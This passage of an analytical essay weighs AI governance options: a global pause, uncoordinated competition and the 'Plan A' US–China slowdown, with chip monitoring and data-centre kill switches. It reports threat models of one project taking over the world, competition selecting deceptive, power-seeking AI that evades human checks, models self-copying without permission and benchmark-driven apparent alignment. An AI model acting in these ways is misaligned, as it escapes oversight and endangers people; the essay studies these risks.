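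Supporters reply that monitoring chips is a much smaller task than governing the world. In the discussion under Belrose's essay, David Manheim asked whether she meant a new international body with military powers or a standard treaty with inspections by several countries. She had allowed for both, but thought a successful pause would very likely need global governance. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, argued that governments would need to regulate only a handful of chip makers and data-centre suppliers, which could equip their products to detect and stop large training runs. The limits on training runs could tighten as algorithms improved. He also expected a taboo to form around AGI, as one has around human cloning, so that few people would try to build it.

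Both sides could be right, because they have different lengths of time in mind. On the figures above, a three-year pause might need nothing more intrusive than data centre inspections. After ten years, much would depend on whether algorithms had kept improving. They might improve more slowly if nobody could test them at large scale, although Barnett thinks most of the progress comes from small experiments. A treaty on chips would leave people free to move between countries with different laws on everything else, so Somin's objection mostly wouldn't apply.

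Having no international authority is also dangerous. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) complained that people who study catastrophic risks have a libertarian bias and notice the risks of government more readily than those of anarchy.

### Would a world regime stagnate?

A global regime might also do harm by decaying. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Will World Government Rot?* that large software systems become tangled and harder to change until somebody replaces them. He thinks legal systems, firms and empires often decay in similar ways. Industries with many competitors keep innovating, but those with only a few large firms innovate much less. A world government would have no competitor to replace it, and if it failed, it would fail everywhere at once.

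Hanson argues by analogy and leaves open whether global governance resembles a firm or a whole industry. He suggests that global governance might decay less if it stayed simple and its parts depended little on one another. A treaty that covered only advanced AI would come closer to meeting those conditions than a world government, since countries could still compete on schools, taxes and medicine. But policy can converge without a treaty. Hanson observes that officials in different countries already hesitate to depart from the international consensus on subjects such as pandemics, aviation and nuclear power.

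A bad global regime would be less likely to last if it decayed. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says that today's forms of government seem unable to manage a whole world and that a world government built on them would probably not survive long. He worries more about a competent world government with bad goals. His example is futarchy, a system he favours in which people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If such a government aimed only to preserve itself and please its residents, it might prevent rivals from emerging while its culture drifted towards extinction.

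AGI could make a world government competent in the same way, so a regime that owns AGI is more likely to last than one that forbids it.

### Tyranny against loss of control

In the discussion under her essay on 21 September 2023, Belrose estimated that the chance of tyranny would be roughly 30–40% if a global pause worked. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. She expected a pause to fail, but that does not affect this comparison, because an unenforced agreement would bring neither the tyranny nor the extra safety.

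Leaving aside the cost of delay, a pause is worthwhile if

fall in AI risk > added risk of tyranny × share of the future's value that tyranny would destroy

The table assumes that the pause removes the alignment risk completely, and shows how much of the future's value a tyranny could destroy before the pause became a mistake. It uses 35%, the middle of Belrose's range, and two lower figures for comparison.

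| Alignment risk without a pause | Pause adds 35 points of tyranny risk | Adds 15 points | Adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 29% | 67% | All of it |
| 20% | 57% | All of it | All of it |
| 40% | All of it | All of it | All of it |

On Belrose's figures, the pause is clearly a mistake. If permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction, the alignment risk would have to exceed 35% to justify the pause, so it would still be a mistake at a risk of 10% or even 20%. Many of the AI researchers in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues use put the risk at 10% or more, but those estimates alone would not answer her objection.

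Some people put the risk above 35%. Aaron Scher, who later co-wrote the halt proposal, said in the same discussion that the arguments suggested about a 60% chance of doom but that his overall estimate was nearer 40%. He could accept Belrose's figure for tyranny and still support a pause. But if the pause removed only half the risk, the 20% row would apply, and he could support it only if he thought tyranny was much less bad than extinction.

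The figure for tyranny is at least as uncertain as the one for alignment. Belrose gave no detailed argument for 30–40%, and the calculation should count only the risk that a pause adds. If the chance of permanent tyranny is 20% under an unrestrained race and 35% under a pause, the pause adds 15 percentage points. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of bad lock-in under a halt as no worse than under today's light-touch approach. If they are right, a halt adds almost no risk of tyranny, and even a small fall in AI risk would justify it by this test.

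A commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay argued that a pause would raise the risk of totalitarianism only slightly, because countries would abandon the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies and that governments have grown greatly over the past two centuries. His reply shows that repressive government is common, but it gives little evidence of how much a pause would add to the risk.

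How long the tyranny would last also matters. A police state without AGI would be terrible for those who lived under it, but it might fall within a century and so destroy only a small part of a very long future. A regime that controlled AGI might last for millions of years. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore fear a joint project that goes wrong more than a halt that becomes repressive.

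Matthew Barnett agrees that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he wants strong evidence first. He recalls that from 1945 to 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist during the First World War, wanted to threaten Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. Russell thought nuclear annihilation was otherwise inevitable, but he was wrong and later changed his mind. The world may have been lucky, but the case is still a warning against giving up a lot of freedom to avoid a disaster that only seems certain.

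### Whose values would governments agree on?

A regime negotiated by many governments might reflect broader values than one imposed by a single winner. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that consensus-based UN talks could reduce an AI agreement to the lowest common denominator. It also reports that countries' values are diverging. Even the American-led "Pax Silica" coalition is openly based on shared interests in supply chains and economic advantage.

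A weak compromise is a problem for safety, since vague rules may stop nobody, but it could reduce the risk of lock-in. Governments with opposing religions and political systems would struggle to agree on a single moral doctrine, but they might all agree to forbid a weapon that could kill everyone. If each had a veto, the agreement would probably settle few questions and leave the rest to later generations.

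But governments also have interests that their citizens may not share, and the strongest is staying in power. Suppose the members of a treaty promised not to use AI to undermine one another's governments. Democracies might accept this as protection against foreign interference, and autocracies might welcome it as protection against revolution. If an incorruptible AI enforced the treaty for ever, the treaty could help to keep every dictator in power. Dictators would have vetoes that their subjects, future generations and any AI systems that turned out to have interests of their own would lack.

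Bargaining should therefore produce an agreement that reflects a broad range of values on issues where governments disagree, but a narrow range where they share an interest against everyone else. Adding members would broaden the range on disputed issues but would not solve the problem of shared interests. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably reflect fewer values than one among many countries, although it might be easier to reach.

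*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that agreements to share power after AGI may be possible only before an intelligence explosion begins. Before then, no government can be sure of winning, so each has some reason to want protection for the losers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This would give more countries the means to resist a regime that abused its power, but inspectors could have more sites to watch.

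### Would a pause give people time to reflect?

Fast progress might push leaders to make their power permanent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could think much faster than people, so inventions, wars and changes of power that once took decades might happen within a year. Even leaders who only wanted to live out their natural lives safely might need to make society far more stable than it is now. A slower pace would reduce that pressure and give people longer to decide what, if anything, should be permanent. In a comment on Belrose's essay, Jack Malde argued that a pause could be useful for designing institutions even if technical alignment research stalled.

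Matthew Barnett expects these benefits to shrink as a pause goes on, while the costs may grow. A very long pause would also change people's values. If human values are fragile enough for AI developers to get them badly wrong, he argues, centuries of cultural change could erase them too. Even a few decades can have a lasting effect on values. East Germans are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, long after reunification.

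This is a good argument against a pause under a police state, where people would be afraid to speak and might never learn to trust one another again. It is much weaker against a few years of inspections in countries that stay free, since people there could keep arguing about what AI should do and whether to end the pause. But a pause long enough to require censoring research on algorithms would restrict that debate too, because people could not openly check whether the danger was still as great as the enforcers claimed.

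## Does uncoordinated development protect a plurality of values?

If a global regime is dangerous because it has no rivals, the simplest protection is to keep plenty of rivals. Under uncoordinated development, each developer could have its own idea of what AI should do, and none could impose it on everyone else. Supporters also expect this approach to correct mistakes faster than a central plan would. It works only if the rivals stay roughly equal and the world survives the mistakes of the least careful developer.

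### Trial and error

In July 2026 Séb Krier of Google DeepMind criticised *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's detailed proposal for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Under the plan, regulators in both countries would ban the most dangerous research, companies would have to publish how they train their models, and the world would gain about ten years before superintelligence. Krier objected that the plan settles too much in advance. He thinks societies do best by trying things and adapting, though he accepts that a few risks, such as biological ones, justify precautions beforehand. He also argued that people learn to understand a technology by developing it, and that they would know much less about AI today if they had paused at GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

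In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it thinks its plan allows more trial and error than a race. It expects that developers in a race would have at most a few months to test ways of aligning AI before they had to hand alignment work over to AI, while Plan A would give them ten years. The project would not have paused development at GPT-2, because it wants developers to continue until AI is about as capable as people can control.

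Trial and error needs many people trying different things, which competition encourages. It also needs time to learn from one attempt before the next, but competition tends to shorten that time. It works only for mistakes that people can undo. A company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters its users, but nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped control. Krier thinks a sudden, uncontrollable leap is unlikely. If so, there would usually be time to correct errors. The AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion that is smooth but takes only months or years.

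One reader of the reply pointed out that forcing companies to publish their research would itself be a very big change, so a fair-minded critic could still say that the plan fixes too much in advance. One of the plan's defenders accepted that it would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects their involvement to go badly.

### Competition as a check on power

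Krier's other main worry is the state, because he thinks governments have committed or enabled more of history's horrors than companies have. A slowdown would give officials monitoring equipment in data centres and the power to shut down most of the computing used for training. He argues that Plan A's inspection system would catch companies that broke the rules but do little to stop officials from abusing it. The AI Futures Project replied that the US government can already look inside data centres, take control of companies in an emergency and block the release of models through export controls. Published research would at least let the public and other countries see what that government sees. But another reader noted that a government that uses these powers today loses political support and might lose in court. A standing inspection system would make using them routine.

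Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, consider the same worry within the West. They think several projects would check one another in ways that written rules could not. Rival developers have the skill to notice wrongdoing, such as an AI secretly trained to be loyal to one person, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep their customers, which gives the rest of the world access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would make a coup easier because there is only one president. It could promise to share access and submit to oversight, but break those promises once it was powerful enough. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly suggests that several projects would remove much of the concern about one dominant project.

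The usual objection to having several projects is that they would race. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but doubt that merging them would help much. Governments can regulate a domestic race, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. Pooling all Western chips in one project might lengthen the American lead over China and so allow a later pause, but it might also prompt China to pool its own chips and try harder to steal the results. Their best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, and think that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects.

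Their preferred world is also less free than Krier's. It has strict security rules, outside oversight, and perhaps a central body that must approve the training of much more capable systems. That body would limit what companies may build, but it would not own the projects or choose their values. The case for several projects is therefore a stronger objection to a joint project than to a verified slowdown, which could leave every company in business.

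### Many developers, but how many values?

Several companies might still offer people a narrow choice. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that whoever trains a model gives it one set of values before anyone else can adapt it. They want "polycentric" alignment, in which many independent bodies decide how AI should behave. Communities would add their own values to a general-purpose model. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online forum might set its own rules for the AI agents that use it. Members who disliked a group's choices could copy its version, change it and leave. In one design, small models trained on the views of particular communities plug into a large shared one, so a new community can join without anyone retraining the large model.

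The present market seems to produce only limited variety in AI models' values. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research in which models' answers over-represented the views of Western, liberal and educated people. In another study, standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like those of the human population. Ten companies using similar data and methods could therefore sell models with much the same outlook. Even a single model could serve many communities if it were adaptable. Competition between countries would add some variety, but perhaps little for people within each country. Chinese law, for example, requires AI systems to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

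Companies can also let the public help write a model's principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 representative participants to draft a set, and the resulting model was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed a similar number of people and changed some of its rules, but rejected some proposals, such as allowing erotica, as too risky. These experiments suggest that public advice need not make a model worse, though the companies still decided which advice to take.

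The freedom to change a model's values is hard to separate from the freedom to remove its safeguards. Laukkonen and colleagues expect most experiments with values to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Futures Project would ban frontier open-weight models, because training a finished model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less computing power than building a new one. It would instead make companies publish their training code, which would let outsiders look for hidden loyalties but would not give communities a model to adapt.

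Laukkonen and colleagues concede that work on preventing harm can probably survive some central direction, but they think central attempts to define a good life end in paternalism or authoritarianism. The concession is more notable because several of them work for AI companies that a slowdown would restrict. An agreement that limited dangerous capabilities and left all other choices to countries and communities would be largely compatible with their argument.

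### Could one project still take over?

Even if ten developers are equally advanced today, one might pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how this could happen, assuming people can align AGI.

The first project to build AGI has to decide what its AI will obey. It may write a constitution, but somebody must interpret the unclear parts and approve any changes. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and any systems the AGI built.

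If there is a large intelligence explosion, the AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gains overwhelming power before others can respond. It might automate almost the whole economy, quickly build an army, and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It could also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence, and claim the resources of space for itself.

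The project would then decide what happens next and would, in practice, be a world government. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

Forethought describes this as a possibility to take seriously, but the argument can fail at several points. If progress is slow, or speeds up only briefly, competitors will catch up. If the project depends on outsiders for chips or anything else it needs to keep improving, those outsiders can bargain with it. Other countries might also threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless they receive a copy of the model.

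A private company is the least likely developer to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more force and can monitor the company. The government could take over the company as soon as it looked too powerful, but that would replace many private projects with one national project, set up in a hurry and without other countries. Uncoordinated development could therefore lead to the same concentration of power that its supporters want to avoid.

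Hadshar and Davidson think governments could prevent a decisive lead. Besides outside oversight, they suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader would also have to sell competitors the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. At the rates MacAskill and Moorhouse give for both, a tenfold gap is about 11 months of progress. If progress became ten times faster, the same gap would be about one month. A month's delay in handing over the weights would then let the leader pull ahead by almost another factor of ten, so the sales would need to be nearly automatic.

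A government can impose such rules on its own companies but not on foreign ones. Keeping several countries equally advanced in AI would take an agreement between them or a lot of luck.

Rising training costs could also reduce the number of developers, even without an intelligence explosion. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. By the same reasoning, five equal projects would need total revenue of more than five times the cost of training one system. A technology that could do most of the world's work could earn that much, and competition law discourages monopolies, so the market need not end with a single company.

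### Does competition reward what people value?

Even if developers stay level, people might still lose influence over the future, because competition spreads whichever AI systems win. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI will evolve much as living things do. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions when companies adapt them for different purposes, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever sells.

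Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents goals and limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Companies will also remove human checks that slow their agents down, or lose business to competitors that do. Over many generations, he expects the most influential systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and hard to switch off. He calls them selfish, meaning only that they act in ways that help them spread, whether or not they intend to. As in the race to build AGI, a careful developer cannot prevent this alone. Hendrycks notes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could stop the process by removing the competition that drives it.

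*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a gentler version, in which people voluntarily hand over one task after another to AI that performs better. Each decision may be sensible, but if governments, economies and cultures no longer depend on people, people lose much of their influence, and parts of life worth preserving may disappear with it.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They put 20 AI agents in a market, all running the same model but with different written instructions, and gave them a hard arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent ran out of money, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. Nobody told the agents how they earned money or whether their answers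 were right.

In one version, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In a second, wrong answers were free but each token (a short piece of text) cost one unit, so an agent that kept writing the starting average of about 310 tokens per problem would go bankrupt in the fifth round. A third version had no money and replaced agents at random.

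| Market | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Original 20 lineages surviving, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 5.1 |
| Charges for length | 37% | 10% | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 6.7 |

When length cost money, agents evolved instructions to answer without working anything out, and accuracy collapsed although nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs of this version, every final agent descended from a single original one. Competition had destroyed the variety it started with. (The rise without selection was not statistically significant and may partly reflect how the copying altered the instructions.)

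This market is a simplified model, and few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. But it shows that the result depends on what buyers can check and pay for. The first market produced excellent agents because it penalized errors. A real market could likewise reward accuracy or low prices, but it might not reward honesty that customers can't verify or penalize harm to people who aren't customers.

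The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Hendrycks goes too far. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he compares AI to a domesticated animal. Farmers breed for obedience as well as output, and people who choose which AI systems to copy can do the same, even in a ruthless market. He agrees that AI would be very dangerous if it began to reproduce without human supervision. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does.

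*Reply to Boudry* (2026) is less confident than Boudry that people will stay on the safe side of that line. It argues that breeders can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Breeding can also produce bad results. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark scores as a selection pressure, since they decide which models attract funding and users. If developers select only for passing the test, the model learns to look aligned without its values improving.

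*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI will not want to dominate people, because developers select it for being useful. It warns that AI may instead slavishly please its users and confirm their false beliefs. This is less frightening than domination, but competition would still be producing something that people would not choose on reflection. Customers and governments could counteract this pressure. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), helping people reduces an AI's chances to reproduce, yet helpful lineages can survive if people support them enough.

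Even AI systems that faithfully serve their users can do harm together. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine rival booking assistants that reserve extra tables to guarantee one, while the restaurants' own AI responds by overbooking. Every system does its job, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot dine. Most countries could fix this by enforcing a rule against phantom bookings. When the competitors are states with automated armies, only an international agreement could supply the rule.

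### More projects, more chances of disaster

Competition also adds risk by increasing the number of attempts. Suppose five projects each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If racing also doubled each project's risk to 4%, that chance would be 18.5%.

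The risks are unlikely to be independent. Developers copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and train on similar data, so a hidden flaw in one system may well be in all of them. If the five projects always failed or succeeded together, the total risk would be 2%, the same as for one project. If half of each project's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total would be about 5.9%. The total risk depends on the number of risky systems rather than companies. A single project that trained five generations of AI, each with a new 2% risk, would also reach 9.6%.

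Extra projects might also reduce the risk. If each of five independent teams had a 40% chance of discovering a reliable way to align superintelligence, the chance that at least one would succeed is 92%. One careful company could also produce evidence of danger that convinced everyone else to slow down. But the others would have to learn of the discovery in time and be willing to use it, and a company might prefer to keep a valuable method secret.

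Hendrycks observes that farmers plant several varieties of a crop so that one disease cannot destroy the whole field. Variety among AI systems similarly makes it less likely that all of them will fail, but more likely that at least one will. A field can lose one variety without harming the rest, so the comparison holds for AI only if other systems could contain a bad one.

The table shows how effective that defence would have to be if each project had an independent 2% risk of building a dangerous system. It also assumes that nobody could contain such a system if the world's only project built it, because no other AI would be strong enough.

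| Number of projects | Risk if one bad system is enough | Share of bad systems others must contain to match a single project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | – |
| 2 | 4.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 80% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 90% |

Nobody knows how well defenders could protect people from a dangerous AI. They would start with most of the world's computing power and could use AI to repair software and develop vaccines, so a misaligned system with a small share of that power might not get far. But an attacker with an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect billions of people, who cannot be repaired or restored from a copy as software can. A trustworthy AI that arrived three months before a dangerous one would help only if people built the defences in that time.

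Theft raises a similar problem. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from but to attract more determined thieves. If thieves had a 50% chance of stealing a model from one large project and only a 30% chance of stealing one from each of three smaller projects, they would have a 66% chance of getting at least one model from the smaller projects.

If each project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risks are independent and defence is useless, then going from one project to five adds 7.6 percentage points of risk. If a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe, five projects are still better as long as they cut the chance of dictatorship by more than that. If dictatorship would be half as bad, the cut has to exceed about 15 points. Hadshar and Davidson put the overall risk from misaligned AI below 10%, so they can reasonably prefer several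 projects. Someone who thinks each project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would put the total for five at 41%, and almost no reduction in the risk of dictatorship would be large enough to make up for that.

A verified slowdown could reduce the number of dangerous attempts without reducing the number of developers, since companies could still compete below the limit and offer people different values.

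## Could a halt or slowdown leave the world worse off?

A halt or slowdown protects people only while governments keep to it. If they abandoned it after several years, companies might resume the race with far more chips, a stock of unused ideas and rivals closer behind them. The agreement would then have made a catastrophe more likely. It could also hold back careful developers while a secret project carried on. The two most detailed proposals address these dangers in very different ways.

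### A treaty to stop

After arguing for a halt in general terms, Aaron Scher and Peter Barnett drafted a treaty with two colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The limit is counted in operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

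| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ on further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ban would start at about a quarter of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

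Anyone with a computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to do enough computation for a training run that needs approval, and about two years to do enough for one that is banned. The owner of a small private cluster could therefore get away with a minor violation but would struggle to commit a major one.

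The coalition would also restrict research on AI algorithms, because Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to undermine the limits. If algorithms improved threefold each year, then in a little over four years a run too small to need approval could match what 10²⁴ operations achieve today. A single discovery can bring a larger gain than a year of such progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

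The halt has to be global because countries that kept going would soon catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would reach the same level in about six months. They think that if China paused too, somebody else would get there in perhaps a couple of years. Members of the coalition would therefore deny AI chips to countries outside it. They would put diplomatic pressure on anyone working towards superintelligence, then impose sanctions, and finally disrupt the project by other means.

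The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last until alignment researchers had solved problems successfully for several years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and governments could prevent misuse. This might take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also concede that it could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course will help those governments more.

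They designed these limits for a world where nobody had yet trained an AI that could do much AI research. Once such an AI exists, they say, governments must also control how people use it, which would require more intrusive inspections. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, so a halt signed now might need some of those controls from the start.

### A slowdown that keeps building

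Plan A, the slowdown that Krier criticised, comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design or make. They would also find existing chips, mostly by looking for large data centres and checking sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. Companies would keep training and selling models there, under a capability limit that the two governments raised together.

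Under one proposal, AI development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Millions or billions of these AIs would then work on aligning superintelligence, inside data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. If alignment was still unsolved, the pause could continue.

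Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says this slowdown would not feel slow. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the scenario, output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. The government pays everyone a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. Kokotajlo argued on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that once machines can do nearly all human work, people can double the number of machines every year, and the economy will grow with them.

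These figures are speculative, and factories, mines and power stations might hold growth back. But even a tenth of that growth rate would be more than double today's. People would therefore lose much less by waiting under Plan A than under a long halt. A halt would still leave existing AI in use, though, and Kokotajlo thinks today's systems alone would change the world about as much as the internet did over 20 years.

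Fast growth would also create a new source of conflict. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, after ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones under international monitoring, so inspectors would have to watch factories and robots as well as data centres.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

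The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that if China hid the other 1.5% and used all of it to build a dangerous military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. By this rule, a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's chips would move about one-seventh as fast as a project with all of them. If the larger project needed a year to get from automated AI research to superintelligence, the hidden one would need about seven, and it would first have to automate its research. So a total of more than ten years is plausible, if the hidden project cannot steal too many ideas from the open ones.

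Kokotajlo also points out that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could build superintelligence in two years should expect that today's huge data centres could be used to build it within months. That belief is a reason to doubt a slowdown would work, but it also makes the present race more alarming.

Finding a chip does not reveal what its owner is doing with it. Under Plan A, data centres that serve customers would have slow links between chips, making them very inefficient for training large models. Research data centres would publish everything they did, so rival companies could spot a dangerous experiment that a government inspector might miss. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the government and industry build prototypes and a first fully verifiable data centre. An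 agreement signed in a hurry would probably have to start with on-site inspectors, as Scher and colleagues propose.

This monitoring could also expose private information. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could read almost anything people asked an AI. Plan A would guarantee immediate deletion of users' data only for AI running on up to 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide. It would allow a million times as much computing power without that guarantee. A member of the Plan A team replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. A larger share would ease the worry about what the rules allow, but a government could later break them.

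### A faster explosion after a collapse

Tom Davidson makes the most important objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan would hold back software while companies kept building data centres. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as at the start of the deal, and by 2040 another 100 times as much. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion would be far faster than one in 2030 would have been.

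Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year if it started in 2030 would then take about two weeks if it started in 2033 and less than a day if it started in 2040. With Kokotajlo's lower figure of a threefold speedup, it would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040.

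The same figure determines how dangerous a hidden project would be, as this rough calculation shows:

| Effect of ten times the computing power | Project with 1.5% of all chips | Explosion after a collapse in 2033 | Explosion after a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research 2 times as fast | 3.5 times slower | 4 times faster | 16 times faster |
| 3 times as fast | 7 times slower | 9 times faster | 81 times faster |
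| 5 times as fast | 19 times slower | 25 times faster | 625 times faster |

If computing power matters a great deal, Plan A is fairly safe from hidden projects, but its collapse would be extremely dangerous. If computing power matters less, a collapse would do less harm, but a hidden project could succeed sooner. It is therefore inconsistent to use the most reassuring figure for both risks.

Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Companies would have to publish new methods, and governments would forbid those they judged too dangerous to use. A government or company that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. By then, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

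Davidson notes that this objection matters less to pessimists. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would be 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, building a huge stock of chips could create a new danger.

### Destroying the new data centres

Kokotajlo's safeguard is to let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. Each country's chips in these data centres would stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. The countries could also build where their rival could easily seize the data centres, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each would keep the computing power it had before the deal, so a new race would start from roughly the old level. He hopes these methods would be less likely to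 cause a world war than missile strikes on each other's territory.

Davidson doubts that it would work. If an intelligence explosion took only days, a rival would have to detect it and act almost at once. Meanwhile, the cheating country could copy its models and methods to safety, disable the switches and send troops to protect its data centres.

He worries most that if one country cheated, the other would decide not to attack. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side refrains from attacking, but this deal holds only if each side is willing to attack, knowing it will lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding, the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because in the scenario it has more than half as much computing power as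 the United States by 2040, but would fall back to a tenth if both sides destroyed everything built since the deal.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo replied that the cost is deliberate, because governments should not be able to destroy data centres over a tariff. He accepted that they might let a rival go ahead if its safety case looked fairly good. He thinks this would still be better than today's situation, because the risk would seem modest only after years of public research and argument.

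This reply depends heavily on governments judging the risk well when they have an enormous financial reason to play it down. Kokotajlo himself worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy. Violations would also be as hard to define as they are for governments that threaten sabotage.

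A simpler solution is not to build the chips. Davidson leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories, and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, companies would need years to build the computing power that would already exist under Plan A. Governments could also switch to Plan A later by building more data centres, but they would be very reluctant to scrap existing ones.

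Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but gives several reasons to prefer Plan A. Unlike chips, which can be destroyed, algorithms can't be uninvented. New kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Safe methods may also need more computing power. For example, an AI that reasons in readable English might cost ten times as much to run as one whose reasoning nobody can follow. Better algorithms would also help hidden projects more than new data centres would, because algorithms are easier to steal.

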